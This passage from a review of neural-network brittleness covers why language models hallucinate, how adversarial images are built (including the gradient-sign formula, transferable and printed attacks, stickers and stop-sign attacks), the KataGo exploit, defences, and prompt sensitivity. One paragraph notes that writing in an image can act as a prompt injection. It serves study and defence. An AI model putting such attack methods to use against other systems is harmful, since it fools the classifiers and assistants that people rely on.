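Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that hallucination comes from the transformer, the network design behind current language models, and not from incentives. A transformer learns which words tend to occur together, but has no access to the things the words refer to. When its training text contains little about a subject, it still has to produce the next token, so it produces something that sounds right. Ackermann and Emanuilov think rewards can change the style of the output, but can't give the model a way to detect that a fact is missing.

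As evidence, they cite their earlier experiments with a "Licensing Oracle", a separate program that checks a model's answers against a database and blocks any the database doesn't support. It blocked every false answer to questions about American rivers and about philosophers. Encouraging the model to abstain, through prompting or further training, had not achieved this.

The perfect score is little evidence of what causes hallucination, because a filter that passes only answers found in a correct database will block false answers from any source, including a person guessing. A transformer does have to produce a continuation, but "I don't know" is also a continuation. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn to write it, but deny that the model has any internal basis for writing it at the right moment.

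Another result from the *Nature* paper counts against that denial. When the prompt didn't mention scoring, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the SimpleQA questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on 63.2%. It was therefore right on 43% of the questions it answered. When the prompt told it to make its best guess, it answered 21.8% correctly and 76.7% wrongly, and abstained on 1.5%. Assuming that its other answers stayed much the same, only about 9% of the extra guesses were right. Such a gap would be unlikely if the model's abstentions depended only on the wording of a question and not on what the model had stored.

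Ackermann and Emanuilov make a stronger case when they argue that incentives can't remove every error. GPT-5 still gave wrong answers to 14% of the questions after the two-answer check, because a model can make the same mistake twice. Their view is also closer to that of Kalai and colleagues than their paper's title suggests. Both groups trace the original errors to the task of imitating text, but they disagree about how far training can correct them.

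### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Several researchers have tried to prove that no training could eliminate hallucination. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, used diagonalization. They numbered all the models from 0, treating each stage of a model's training as a separate entry, and numbered all possible questions the same way. They then defined the correct answer to question 0 as something other than model 0's reply, the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's reply, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong on at least one question, however long it was trained.

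A small change makes every model wrong infinitely often. The correct answer to question 5 now differs from the replies that models 0 to 5 give to it, and the same rule applies to every other question. Model 5 is therefore wrong on question 5 and every later question.

Xu and colleagues' proof is valid, but they define the correct answers so that the models fail. Facts about birthdays or court cases don't depend on a model's output. They also allow exactly one correct output for each question, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination unless it happens to be that output.

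Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, add a case that doesn't depend on made-up answers. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop on that input. A model that has to answer yes or no to such questions must get infinitely many of them wrong. If it made only finitely many mistakes, someone could add a list of corrections and obtain the program that Turing proved impossible. The proof no longer applies if the model may refuse to answer. Mohsin and colleagues say that refusing "reveals incompleteness", but a model that refuses hasn't given a false answer.

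In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for models with no training beyond pretraining. They describe a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator. It can give the chemical symbol for gold or work out 3 + 8, for example, and it replies "I don't know" to anything it can't answer. The program never hallucinates, but it would be of little use as a chatbot.

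*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) shows that in some subjects, a system that never errs must leave some answerable questions unanswered. One example is a formal theory of arithmetic with addition and multiplication, in which some statements have a proof, some have a disproof and some have neither. Suppose a program replied to every statement, saying "yes" to the provable ones, "no" to the disprovable ones, and "yes", "no" or "I don't know" to the rest. Its "yes" answers would separate the provable statements from the disprovable ones, and logicians have proved that no program can do this. A program that always replies and never errs must therefore say "I don't know" to some statements that have a proof or a disproof.

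The limit depends on the subject. Arithmetic with addition alone has a procedure that determines whether any statement is true or false, so a program could in principle judge them all correctly. Imamura points out that the result concerns the worst case and doesn't estimate how often real chatbots hallucinate.

A language model can fail on infinitely many questions and still rarely make errors in practice, as the title of *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) suggests. Suppose users ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time and so on. If a model fails on every question after the twentieth, users would see an error only about once in a million questions. The impossibility proofs rule out a model that answers every question correctly, but they don't justify accepting invented citations or birthdays,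 since the model could have abstained.

### What happens inside the model

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described part of the mechanism that determines when a Claude model declines to answer. Declining was the default in the model they examined, but recognising a familiar name could suppress it. This can lead the model to invent an answer when it has seen a name often enough to recognise it but hasn't stored the fact that the user wants.

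This mechanism fits Fan and colleagues' observation that models declined to answer more often when asked about made-up artworks and papers than about obscure real ones. It also weakens the claim that a transformer contains nothing that could hold back an answer. But evidence from inside one model doesn't show how many hallucinations this mechanism causes, or whether other companies' models work the same way.

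A model can also go wrong when it has the facts it needs. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 2,925 questions that describe a scientist and ask which of two similar people fits. One detail in each description rules out one of them. For example, a question might describe a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" and offer Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as answers. A model that follows the strong link between relativity and Einstein and overlooks the "not" will choose Einstein, which is wrong.

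Without web search, error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 in non-reasoning mode. The researchers also asked the models separately about the deciding fact for each of the two scientists. In 36% to 80% of the errors, depending on the model and its settings, the model answered both of these questions correctly. It got both wrong in at most 5.5% of the errors. When the prompt included profiles of the two scientists, six of the eight model settings produced no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%.

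Missing knowledge still made errors more likely. Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a low reasoning setting, chose the wrong scientist 19% of the time when it had learned both facts and 40% of the time when it hadn't. The 80% figure comes from one setting of a Gemini model that had learned both facts for nearly all the questions, so most of its few errors were bound to fall in that group.

Hu and colleagues believe that associations common in the training text override the detail that should decide the answer. Their evidence is indirect, because they couldn't inspect the companies' training data or the models' internal workings. They suggest that the errors come from specific links, such as the one between a person and a particular prize or university. A simple preference for famous names doesn't explain the errors, because every model setting made fewer mistakes when the wrong scientist was the more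 famous of the two.

These errors differ from an invented birthday, which the study did not cover. A model that doesn't know a birthday can avoid a false answer by abstaining, but in these errors the model has the fact and needs to use it properly. Comparing several of the model's answers may not reveal the mistake. When Hu and colleagues tried to detect such errors in a small Llama model, a method that measures disagreement between answers scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. A method that compared the answer with full profiles of both scientists scored 0.99.

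## Inputs designed to fool a network

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered or constructed so that a network gets it wrong. The attacker chooses a wrong answer first, then searches for an input that produces it. The best-known adversarial examples are photographs that look normal to people, and they are the clearest demonstrations of brittleness.

### Photographs that turn into ostriches

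Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave these inputs their name. They took a photograph that an image classifier labelled correctly and picked a wrong label for it. An algorithm then looked for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the classifier output the wrong label. If x is the original image, f the classifier and l the chosen label, the task is to find the smallest r for which

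f(x + r) = l

while every pixel value stays within its permitted range. The algorithm only approximates the smallest change, but that was enough. The researchers succeeded with every image they tried on every network they studied. AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich", although each looked almost identical to the original.

Random changes do far less damage than designed ones, because the direction of a change matters much more than its size. On images of handwritten digits, designed changes averaging about 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced a network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise more than ten times as strong made the digits almost unreadable to people, but a network still got 51% of them right.

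Some altered images also fool networks that the attacker never used, an effect called transfer. Images designed for one small digit-reading network fooled a second network of a different size 20.3% of the time. Random noise about one and a half times as strong as the designed changes never fooled the second network, and noise more than four times as strong fooled it only 5% of the time. Images designed for the second network fooled the first only 6.6% of the time. Because of transfer, an attacker who can't inspect a company's model can design an input on another model and hope it also fools the company's.

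### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, not because they are complex, as many researchers had first thought. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, so a small change to one value causes a small, proportional change in the total. But an image has many values, and an attacker can change all of them at once, so the small changes can add up to a large one.

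Their method reuses the calculation behind training. But instead of adjusting the weights to reduce the loss, the number that measures the network's error, the attacker adjusts the pixels to increase it:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Here J is the loss, y is the correct label and ∇ₓJ is the gradient, a list of how quickly the loss rises or falls as each pixel value increases. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, +1 or −1. Every pixel value therefore changes by the same small amount, ε, in the direction that increases the loss.

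A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, because each pixel has one for red, one for green and one for blue. Suppose a linear model computes how far the score of a wrong label lies above the score of the right one, using weights with an average absolute size of 0.01. With ε = 0.007, the score shifts by

150,528 × 0.01 × 0.007 ≈ 10.5

Classifiers usually turn scores into probabilities with an exponential function, so this shift multiplies the odds of the wrong label against the right one by e^10.5, or about 36,000. If the right label was 1,000 times as likely as the wrong one before the change, the wrong label is now about 36 times as likely as the right one. If each value had moved up or down at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out. With weights of equal size, the typical shift would have been only about 0.03.

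Goodfellow and colleagues produced what became the standard illustration, an altered photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, another image classifier, labels "gibbon". They used ε = 0.007, which changes each pixel value by about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. On handwritten digits they used a much larger ε of 0.25, which leaves the digits readable. One network then misread 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

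The success of such a crude method supports the linear account, but a later test suggests the account is only approximate. Many networks are made up of linear pieces joined where the slope changes, so if the account were literally true, a photograph and its altered version should lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie on different pieces, and that the network is less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. Small changes can still add up across several pieces if the slopes mostly agree, so the arithmetic is still a good explanation of why the number of pixels matters. It doesn't explain why different networks learn weights that make them vulnerable to the same changes.

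### Flaws in the network or patterns in the data

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that the alterations use real patterns in the training images. Training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. If a faint texture is more common in photographs of cats than of dogs, the classifier will use it alongside ears and tails. An attacker can then add the texture to a photograph of a dog to make the classifier label it a cat, without a person noticing the change.

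They call a pattern "useful" if it goes with the correct label on average, and "robust" if it remains useful after an attacker has made the worst permitted change. With two labels, written as y = +1 and y = −1, and a number f(x) measuring the pattern in image x, the two conditions are

useful: average of y × f(x) > 0

robust: average of the lowest y × f(x + δ) that a permitted change δ can produce > 0

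Suppose f is +1 when the texture points to "cat" and −1 when it points to "dog", and it is right in 90% of photographs. The first average is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the texture is very useful. If an attacker can use invisible changes to make the texture point to the wrong label in every photograph, the second average is −1.

To test the idea, the researchers built a training set in which nearly every label looked wrong. For example, they altered a photograph of a dog until an ordinary classifier labelled it "cat", then gave it that label in the training set. They trained a new network only on these images and tested it on normal, correctly labelled photographs. If the alterations only exploited meaningless quirks of the first classifier, the new network should have learned nothing useful about real cats.

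| Training images | Accuracy on normal photographs |
|---|---|
| Unaltered, with correct labels | 95.3% |
| Altered, with a new label chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Altered, with the same new label for every image of a kind | 43.7% |

These figures are for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, so guessing would give 10%. The 43.7% is the most striking result because the network could only do well by learning from the faint patterns. In that version every dog might be labelled "cat", so a network that learned from visible shapes would get real dogs wrong. This also addresses the objection that traces of visible features in the altered images could have slightly raised the 63.3%.

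The theory also explains transfer. Networks trained on similar photographs learn similar faint patterns, so an alteration that exploits those patterns works on many networks. Ilyas and colleagues never claimed that the theory covers every case. They mention that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't use such patterns, and that a new network trained on those examples can't learn to classify normal photographs.

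In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) distinguished attacks that exploit patterns in the data from "adversarial bugs", which fool only the attacked network. They trained four more copies of that network, each from different random starting weights. If an altered image also changes the copies' outputs, it probably exploits a pattern in the data. When they allowed only very small changes, a sizeable share of successful attacks were bugs, while most of the stronger attacks used patterns in the data.

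The bugs are also fragile. Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured the altered images. Ordinary adversarial images kept their wrong label about 95% of the time. Images designed not to transfer kept it only 4% of the time, and about 86% went back to the correct label. Both sides of the dispute were therefore right about some attacks. The researchers caution that there is probably no sharp boundary between the two kinds of image. Their test also depends on separately trained copies learning much the same thing.

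*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of the faint patterns that fool networks are entangled with visible features, even though they seem meaningless on their own. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), researchers averaged the alterations that several networks produced for one photograph. Much of the noise cancelled out, and frog shapes appeared. If the alterations carry a trace of the wrong category, people might respond to it too.

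### The effect on people

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with 38 people. The researchers altered photographs to fool ten networks at once, after adding a filter that blurred the images roughly as the eye does. Participants saw each photograph for 63 or 71 milliseconds and had to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The alterations were visible, changing pixel values by up to 40 on a scale of 0 to 255, but people with time to look could still tell what the photograph showed.

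Participants made more mistakes on the altered photographs than on the originals or on photographs with the same alteration added upside down, so the extra noise alone can't explain the result. In another condition, neither of the labels participants could choose was right. People shown an aeroplane altered to make the networks classify it as a dog chose "dog" more often than chance would predict.

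Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, gave people unlimited viewing time instead of a fifteenth of a second, and used much smaller changes. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph, such as one of an omelette, and asked which looked more like a cat. With changes of at most 2 steps out of 255, people picked the version altered towards the named category 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that the researchers hadn't used to make the images picked it 85.3% of the time.

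The 2-point effect is small, but it was consistent across about 390 participants and grew with larger changes. People also chose differently from the same pair of images when they had to look for a different category, so they were probably not just choosing the sharper or less distorted picture.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, tried the experiment on an audience in December 2023. He estimates that about 50% more hands went up for the image altered towards "cat" than for the other (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*). That is a split of about 60 to 40, much larger than the average effect in the experiments. The estimate rests on one pair of images and a rough count of hands, and people in a room can see how their neighbours vote.

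Earlier research on human agreement with networks gave conflicting results. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people could predict the labels that machines gave to a wide range of images, including some that looked like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of this agreement to educated guesses based on colour and other superficial clues. Agreement fell to near chance when the researchers controlled for the choice of images and labels. Many of those images were obviously strange, so the findings don't settle what happens with subtle changes to ordinary photographs.

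People therefore respond to these alterations too, but the experiments don't show that they are fooled to the same degree as machines. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people directly what a single altered photograph showed, the participants made few errors, even with changes of up to 16 steps. A network can switch from "elephant" to "clock", whereas a person still sees an elephant and leans very slightly towards "clock" if forced to choose.

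### From image files to printed objects

The early attacks edited image files directly, which an attacker can't do when a system gets its images from its own camera. Printing and photographing an image blurs it and changes its colours, which could erase a pattern that depends on exact pixel values. For *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed altered photographs on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone, under normal indoor lighting and from roughly straight ahead. They cropped the pictures and ran them through Inception v3, the classifier they had used to design the alterations.

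They compared Goodfellow's one-step method with a more refined one that takes many small steps towards the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The table gives the share of images that Inception v3 labelled correctly when pixel values were changed by up to 16 out of 255. They tested each method on its own set of 102 randomly chosen photographs.

| Images | As files | Printed and photographed |
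|---|---|---|
| One-step method: originals | 85.3% | 79.8% |
| One-step method: altered | 36.3% | 36.4% |
| Refined method: originals | 79.4% | 71.1% |
| Refined method: altered | 1.0% | 60.0% |

The cruder alterations kept almost all their effect after printing, while the refined ones mostly failed because they rely on subtler patterns, which printing and photographing are more likely to destroy. The classifier misclassified nearly two-thirds of the printed images altered with the cruder, one-step method, but it also misclassified a fifth of the originals.

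The researchers then pointed a phone at the printouts, using an image-recognition app that ran a different network. The app correctly labelled a clean picture of a washing machine as a "washer" but mislabelled altered versions. They also showed this live at GeekPwn 2016, a security event. They give no success rate for the app, so the demonstration shows that altered images can fool a different network through a camera, but not how often.

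Fooling a classifier with a flat sheet of paper photographed from the front is relatively easy. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues designed objects to fool a classifier from many angles. Their algorithm simulated the object in many positions, at different distances and under different lighting, and searched for a surface pattern that worked well on average across these conditions. For printed objects, it also simulated camera noise and errors in the printer's colours.

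Researchers 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern designed to make the image classifier Inception v3 label it a rifle, a label they had picked at random. In 100 photographs from various viewpoints, the classifier labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82, gave another wrong label in 16 and was right in 2. A printed baseball was less effective. The classifier labelled it "espresso" in 59 photographs, gave another wrong label in 31 and was right in 10. Without the patterns, it classified both objects correctly. The researchers had full access to the classifier, so these success rates apply to an attacker who knows exactly which network to fool.

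In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) designed a colourful, openly visible sticker that makes a classifier report a toaster, whatever else is in view. Their algorithm placed the sticker on many photographs in random positions, sizes and orientations, and adjusted its pattern to raise the probability of "toaster". An attacker could print the sticker without knowing anything about the scene where it would appear.

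In their demonstration, the network VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the sticker beside the banana, the network labelled the photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence. Each percentage is the network's confidence in its label for a single photograph. To measure how often the attack succeeded, the researchers digitally pasted patches onto 400 random images at each of several sizes, and found that a picture of a real toaster worked much less well than the patches. The sticker was also weaker against an unfamiliar system, a commercial phone app, where it had some effect only when it filled a large part of the picture.

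Brown and colleagues think the sticker works because a classifier must give the whole image one label. The classifier learns to pick out the most prominent object, and the sticker is more prominent to it than any real object. They expected a system that locates every object in a scene to label the sticker a toaster and still find the banana.

Researchers led by Ivan Evtimov made classifiers misread stop signs by adding stickers or covering the sign with a printed poster. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), a survey, describes high success rates for such attacks on road-sign classifiers under varied real-world conditions. It also covers patches designed to fool automatic shop checkouts. However, a car's camera captures a sign many times at different sizes as the car approaches a junction, and the car's software may also use maps or other sensors. A success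 rate for single photographs therefore doesn't measure how often a car would fail to stop.

Chatbots and robots that accept pictures as well as text also use a neural network to process the pixels, so altered images are a concern for them too. Unlike image classifiers, they can also be attacked through writing in the picture, because they can read it. A sign with a command on it, and no hidden pattern, could work as a prompt injection if the model follows the words as if they came from its user.

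### An amateur beats a superhuman Go program

An adversarial input can also be a strategy in a game. In February 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player from the United States, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a neural-network program that normally beats the best human players. He had learned his strategy from another program, which researchers had trained to find KataGo's weaknesses by playing against it repeatedly. He had no computer help during the games.

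The strategy was to slowly encircle a large group of KataGo's stones while playing distracting moves elsewhere on the board. KataGo failed to detect the danger until it was too late to save the group. Every move was legal and visible, and a competent human player would have seen the threat. This kind of position hardly ever arises in normal games, so KataGo's strong play against ordinary opponents did not reveal the weakness.

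KataGo's developer added such positions to its training, and in 2024 researchers tested this and other defences, including a different network design. Some of the defences stopped the original attack, but none withstood new attackers trained to beat the defended program. Many of the new winning strategies were variations on the same encirclement. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, which should make it one of the easier settings to defend.

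### What defences achieve

The most direct defence is adversarial training, which adds altered images with their correct labels to the training set and keeps producing new ones as the network changes. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, the error rate on altered images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the network was still 81.4% confident, on average, when it was wrong. Training with random noise of the same size hardly helped, with error rates of 86% to 90%, because random changes rarely move an image in a direction that causes errors.

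Many other defences seemed to work until someone designed an attack for them. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. A year later they and Anish Athalye showed that several published defences stopped the standard attacks by making the gradient hard to calculate, but other methods could still find inputs that fooled the network. A defence therefore needs testing against attackers who know how it works.

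Adversarial training has lasted better, within limits. In the 2026 experiments by Crawford and colleagues, an adversarially trained network correctly classified 61.6% of images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with only ten possible labels, when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255. The protection broke down as the permitted change approached 32 steps, because the attack could then alter the patterns that the network relied on. The network still resisted adversarial bugs.

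Cleaning the training data has proved less effective. Ilyas and colleagues produced a version of CIFAR-10 meant to contain mainly robust patterns, and reported that ordinary training on it gave a fairly robust network. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with changes of up to 8 steps, accuracy under attack was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the cleaned images still contained patterns an attacker could exploit.

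Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee. In randomized smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analysed in 2019, a classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and the software takes the most common answer. If one label leads the others by a wide enough margin, no change below a calculated size can alter the result, though sampling error leaves a small chance that the guarantee is wrong. The guarantee doesn't cover larger changes, and a bright sticker is far above the limit. Brown and colleagues designed their sticker partly to show that defending against invisible changes isn't enough.

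Making a network more robust can also reduce its accuracy on normal photographs, because it ignores faint patterns that help to identify them. Larger training sets and training one network on several tasks both seem to help, according to studies that Veerabadran and colleagues cite. But the weakness goes beyond a few badly trained networks. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a theoretical paper, claims that small changes to an input can fool most convolutional networks, a design that has long been standard for recognising images.

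## Wording, irrelevant details and trick questions

It takes an algorithm to find the pixel changes that make an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon, but anyone who can type can try to make a language model fail. They can reword a question, asking "What is the length of the Nile?" instead of "How long is the Nile?". They can add an irrelevant detail, such as "My sister sailed down it last year". Or they can ask a trick question, which resembles a familiar question but has a different answer.

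Rewordings and irrelevant details test for brittleness because the tester compares two prompts that should get the same answer. A trick question is a single prompt, so a wrong answer to it is an error, but it shows brittleness only if the model correctly answers another version that differs in a way that should not matter. Audiences tend to treat failures on all three as the same weakness.

### Rewording and the marking problem

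Melanie Sclar and colleagues kept the questions the same and changed only the formatting, such as capital letters, spaces and the marks that separate parts of a prompt. Sadrieh (2026) reports in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* that the largest accuracy gap Sclar's group found between equivalent formats was 76 percentage points. Another group found a gap of about 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a model from 2023.

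In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues argued that much of this sensitivity came from how testers marked the answers. In many multiple-choice tests, the marking program takes the listed option to which the model gives the highest probability as its answer, instead of checking a written reply. If a template leads the model to phrase its answer differently, the program can mark it wrong even though the model would have written a correct reply. Other programs count the words that a reply shares with the reference answer, so a correct answer in different words loses marks.

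To measure the effect of marking, the researchers gave four small open models and three commercial ones (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) the questions from six benchmarks in 12 prompt templates each. The templates varied the instructions and the answer format but not the questions. Where a standard marking program existed, they compared its results with those of a language model that judged whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer.

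On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Google's Gemma 2 scored from 25% to 90% depending on the template when the marking was rigid. The standard deviation fell from 28 points to 0.5 when a language model marked the replies. The four open models were also ranked more consistently, with the average correlation between rankings from different templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time. On a set of maths problems, a program that recognised equivalent formulas also gave stable results, so testers don't always need a language model to mark fairly.

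Better marking did not remove the effect everywhere. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. People also checked one model's answers to 300 questions, each asked in all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. Hua and colleagues see this as evidence of stability, but for the other 27%, the choice of template could decide whether the model was right. Sampling can't explain this, because the model always chose the most likely token.

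Average accuracy can hide such changes. Suppose rewording a set of questions makes a model miss 10 that it previously got right and get 10 right that it previously missed. Its accuracy is unchanged, but a user asking any of those 20 questions would get a different answer depending on the wording.

*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports on four systems that answer questions about images of diseased tissue. Rewording changed between 8% and 23% of their answers but had no measurable effect on their accuracy. In *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), researchers used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to label 1,000 work tasks by their exposure to automation. Three rewordings of the instructions left 84% to 89% of the yes-or-no labels unchanged, and most of the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring levels of exposure. Some of these changes could be ordinary variation between identical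 runs.

Sadrieh's experiments help to explain why averages vary less than individual answers when the wording changes. On average, 54% of the variability in results for individual examples came from the combination of a particular phrasing and example. A phrasing that worsens the result on one question may improve it on another, and no single phrasing was reliably the best.

Other results support Hua and colleagues. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) compared four models' decisions on 262 prompts and reworded versions of them, and found no statistically reliable shift in the models' overall choices. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) attribute a significant part of the reported prompt sensitivity to the use of prompts with minimal instructions. If a prompt doesn't specify the kind of answer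 required, the model has to guess, and its guess can change with the wording.

*Brittlebench* (2026) reports that typos and changes in spacing lower the average accuracy of even the largest models by several points. GPT-5 (2025), with its reasoning set to a minimum, lost the most accuracy of the models tested. Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) lost about as much as the open models.

The evidence on health questions sounds more alarming but is weaker. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) gives the example of a 72-year-old smoker with a productive cough, wheezing and a barrel chest. A model correctly diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, but chose pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) when the sentence structure changed. Alkaeed concludes that models usually cope with synonyms but often fail when the sentence structure changes. However, the models were old, such as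 GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and ClinicalBERT. The method for finding synonyms also raises doubts, since one of its examples replaces "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope" (the instrument), and a model could reasonably respond differently to that change.

Fair marking removes much of the apparent sensitivity to wording when models are compared. This is less reassuring for a patient who asks one question, because a model with a stable average score can still change its answer when the question is reworded.

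### Why equivalent prompts diverge

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked for an explanation inside the network by following the row of numbers that a model uses to predict the next token as it passed through the layers. One might expect the rows for two prompts with the same meaning to become more alike as the layers strip away differences in wording. Through much of its depth, an image classifier similarly makes the rows for photographs of the same kind of object more alike.

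Liu and Chu found that language models push equivalent prompts apart. In Llama 3.2-3B, the distance between the rows for two such prompts grew from almost 0 to about 70 over the layers. They then estimated how much this distance could affect the probability p of the correct next token:

|log p(reworded) − log p(original)| ≤ G × D, approximately

Here D is the distance between the two rows, and G measures how steeply the log probability changes as the row changes. If G is 0.02 and D is 70, the limit is 1.4, so the rewording could multiply or divide the probability of the correct token by up to about four (e^1.4 ≈ 4.1). That could easily change which token is most likely.

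The formula gives only an upper limit. Two rows can be far apart and still lead to the same answer if they differ in ways that the later calculations ignore. The approximation is also most accurate when the rows are close together. The comparison with the image classifier is uneven because Liu and Chu scaled that network's rows to length 1, so no distance between them can exceed 2. A distance of 70 must come from unscaled rows, so some of the growth may only mean that the rows got longer.

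The researchers found stronger evidence by forcing the difference between two prompts' rows to zero at a chosen layer, which made the model less sensitive to the wording. This shows that the internal difference contributes to the different outputs, though making two internal states identical should make the outputs more alike anyway. They tested models with at most 4 billion parameters, some as old as GPT-2, so the explanation is still unproven for the much larger models behind current chatbots.

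### Details that should not matter

GSM-Symbolic, a test that Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues published in 2024, made irrelevant details a popular subject for demonstrations. The researchers turned school maths problems into templates so that a program could swap in new names and numbers. In one version, they added a remark that sounded relevant but didn't affect the calculation. When one problem asked how many kiwis a boy picked over three days and mentioned that five were smaller than average, some models subtracted the five.

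CatAttack, from 2025, searched automatically for irrelevant sentences that would mislead a model when added to a maths question, such as a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives. The researchers searched with one model and then tried the sentences on stronger ones, much as an attacker can design an altered image on one network and use it against another.

Both papers reported more wrong answers with the additions, but they don't show how often a casual remark would cause an error. CatAttack selected its sentences because they caused wrong answers. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) critically re-evaluates GSM-Symbolic, and newer models have replaced the ones tested in both papers.

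In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a harmless clause to questions about everyday decisions, for example that a couch had a light grey fabric cover, and found almost no effect. Across ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, the clause changed the results by between −2.3 and +0.1 percentage points. The experiment is not a replication of the maths tests, because a couch's colour gives a model nothing to calculate with, whereas "five of them were smaller" gives it a number to subtract.

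Numbers seem more likely than other details to mislead a model. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,145 requests that can't work as stated, such as carrying water with a slotted spoon or refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Each request included figures that invited a calculation. Models failed more often on requests with more figures, although those requests may also have been harder in other ways.

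Word order can also lead a model to the wrong answer. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" and then swapped the two names. They also asked for each river's length separately. Models often chose the wrong river even though the lengths they gave pointed to the right one. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item appeared in the position it tended to choose. Larger models relied more on such figures, and writing out the steps helped models of every size. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about leading commercial models.

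### Counting letters

Many chatbots have given the wrong answer to "How many Rs are there in 'strawberry'?" A small child could count them by looking at the letters, but a language model doesn't receive the word as letters. Suppose the software splits it into the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry". The model receives three rows of numbers, which don't list the letters in each token. To answer correctly, it must have learned from other text that "str" contains one R and "berry" contains two, and then add them up.

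A model can often count letters correctly by writing the word out one letter at a time, as DeepSeek-R1 did with "DEEPSEEK". Each letter then usually becomes a separate token, which the model can count. A tester can also put hyphens between the letters in the prompt. If the model answers correctly for "s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y" but regularly fails on "strawberry", it is brittle, because the correct count is the same for both spellings.

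Asking how many r's are in "strawberry" is now a poor test because the answer appears in many articles and discussions. A model may have learned to reply "three" without getting any better at counting letters. An uncommon or invented word works better in a demonstration.

### Walk or drive to the car wash?

In February 2026 social media users shared a new trick question for chatbots. The user wants to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks, "Should I walk or drive?" Many chatbots recommended walking because the distance was short. But the car has to be at the car wash, so the user should drive.

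*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, which Wunderlich published on 19 February, sent the question to each model ten times, with no other instructions and a choice between "walk" and "drive". Wunderlich works with Opper, a company that provides access to AI models.

| Correct answers out of 10 | Number of models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok-4 |
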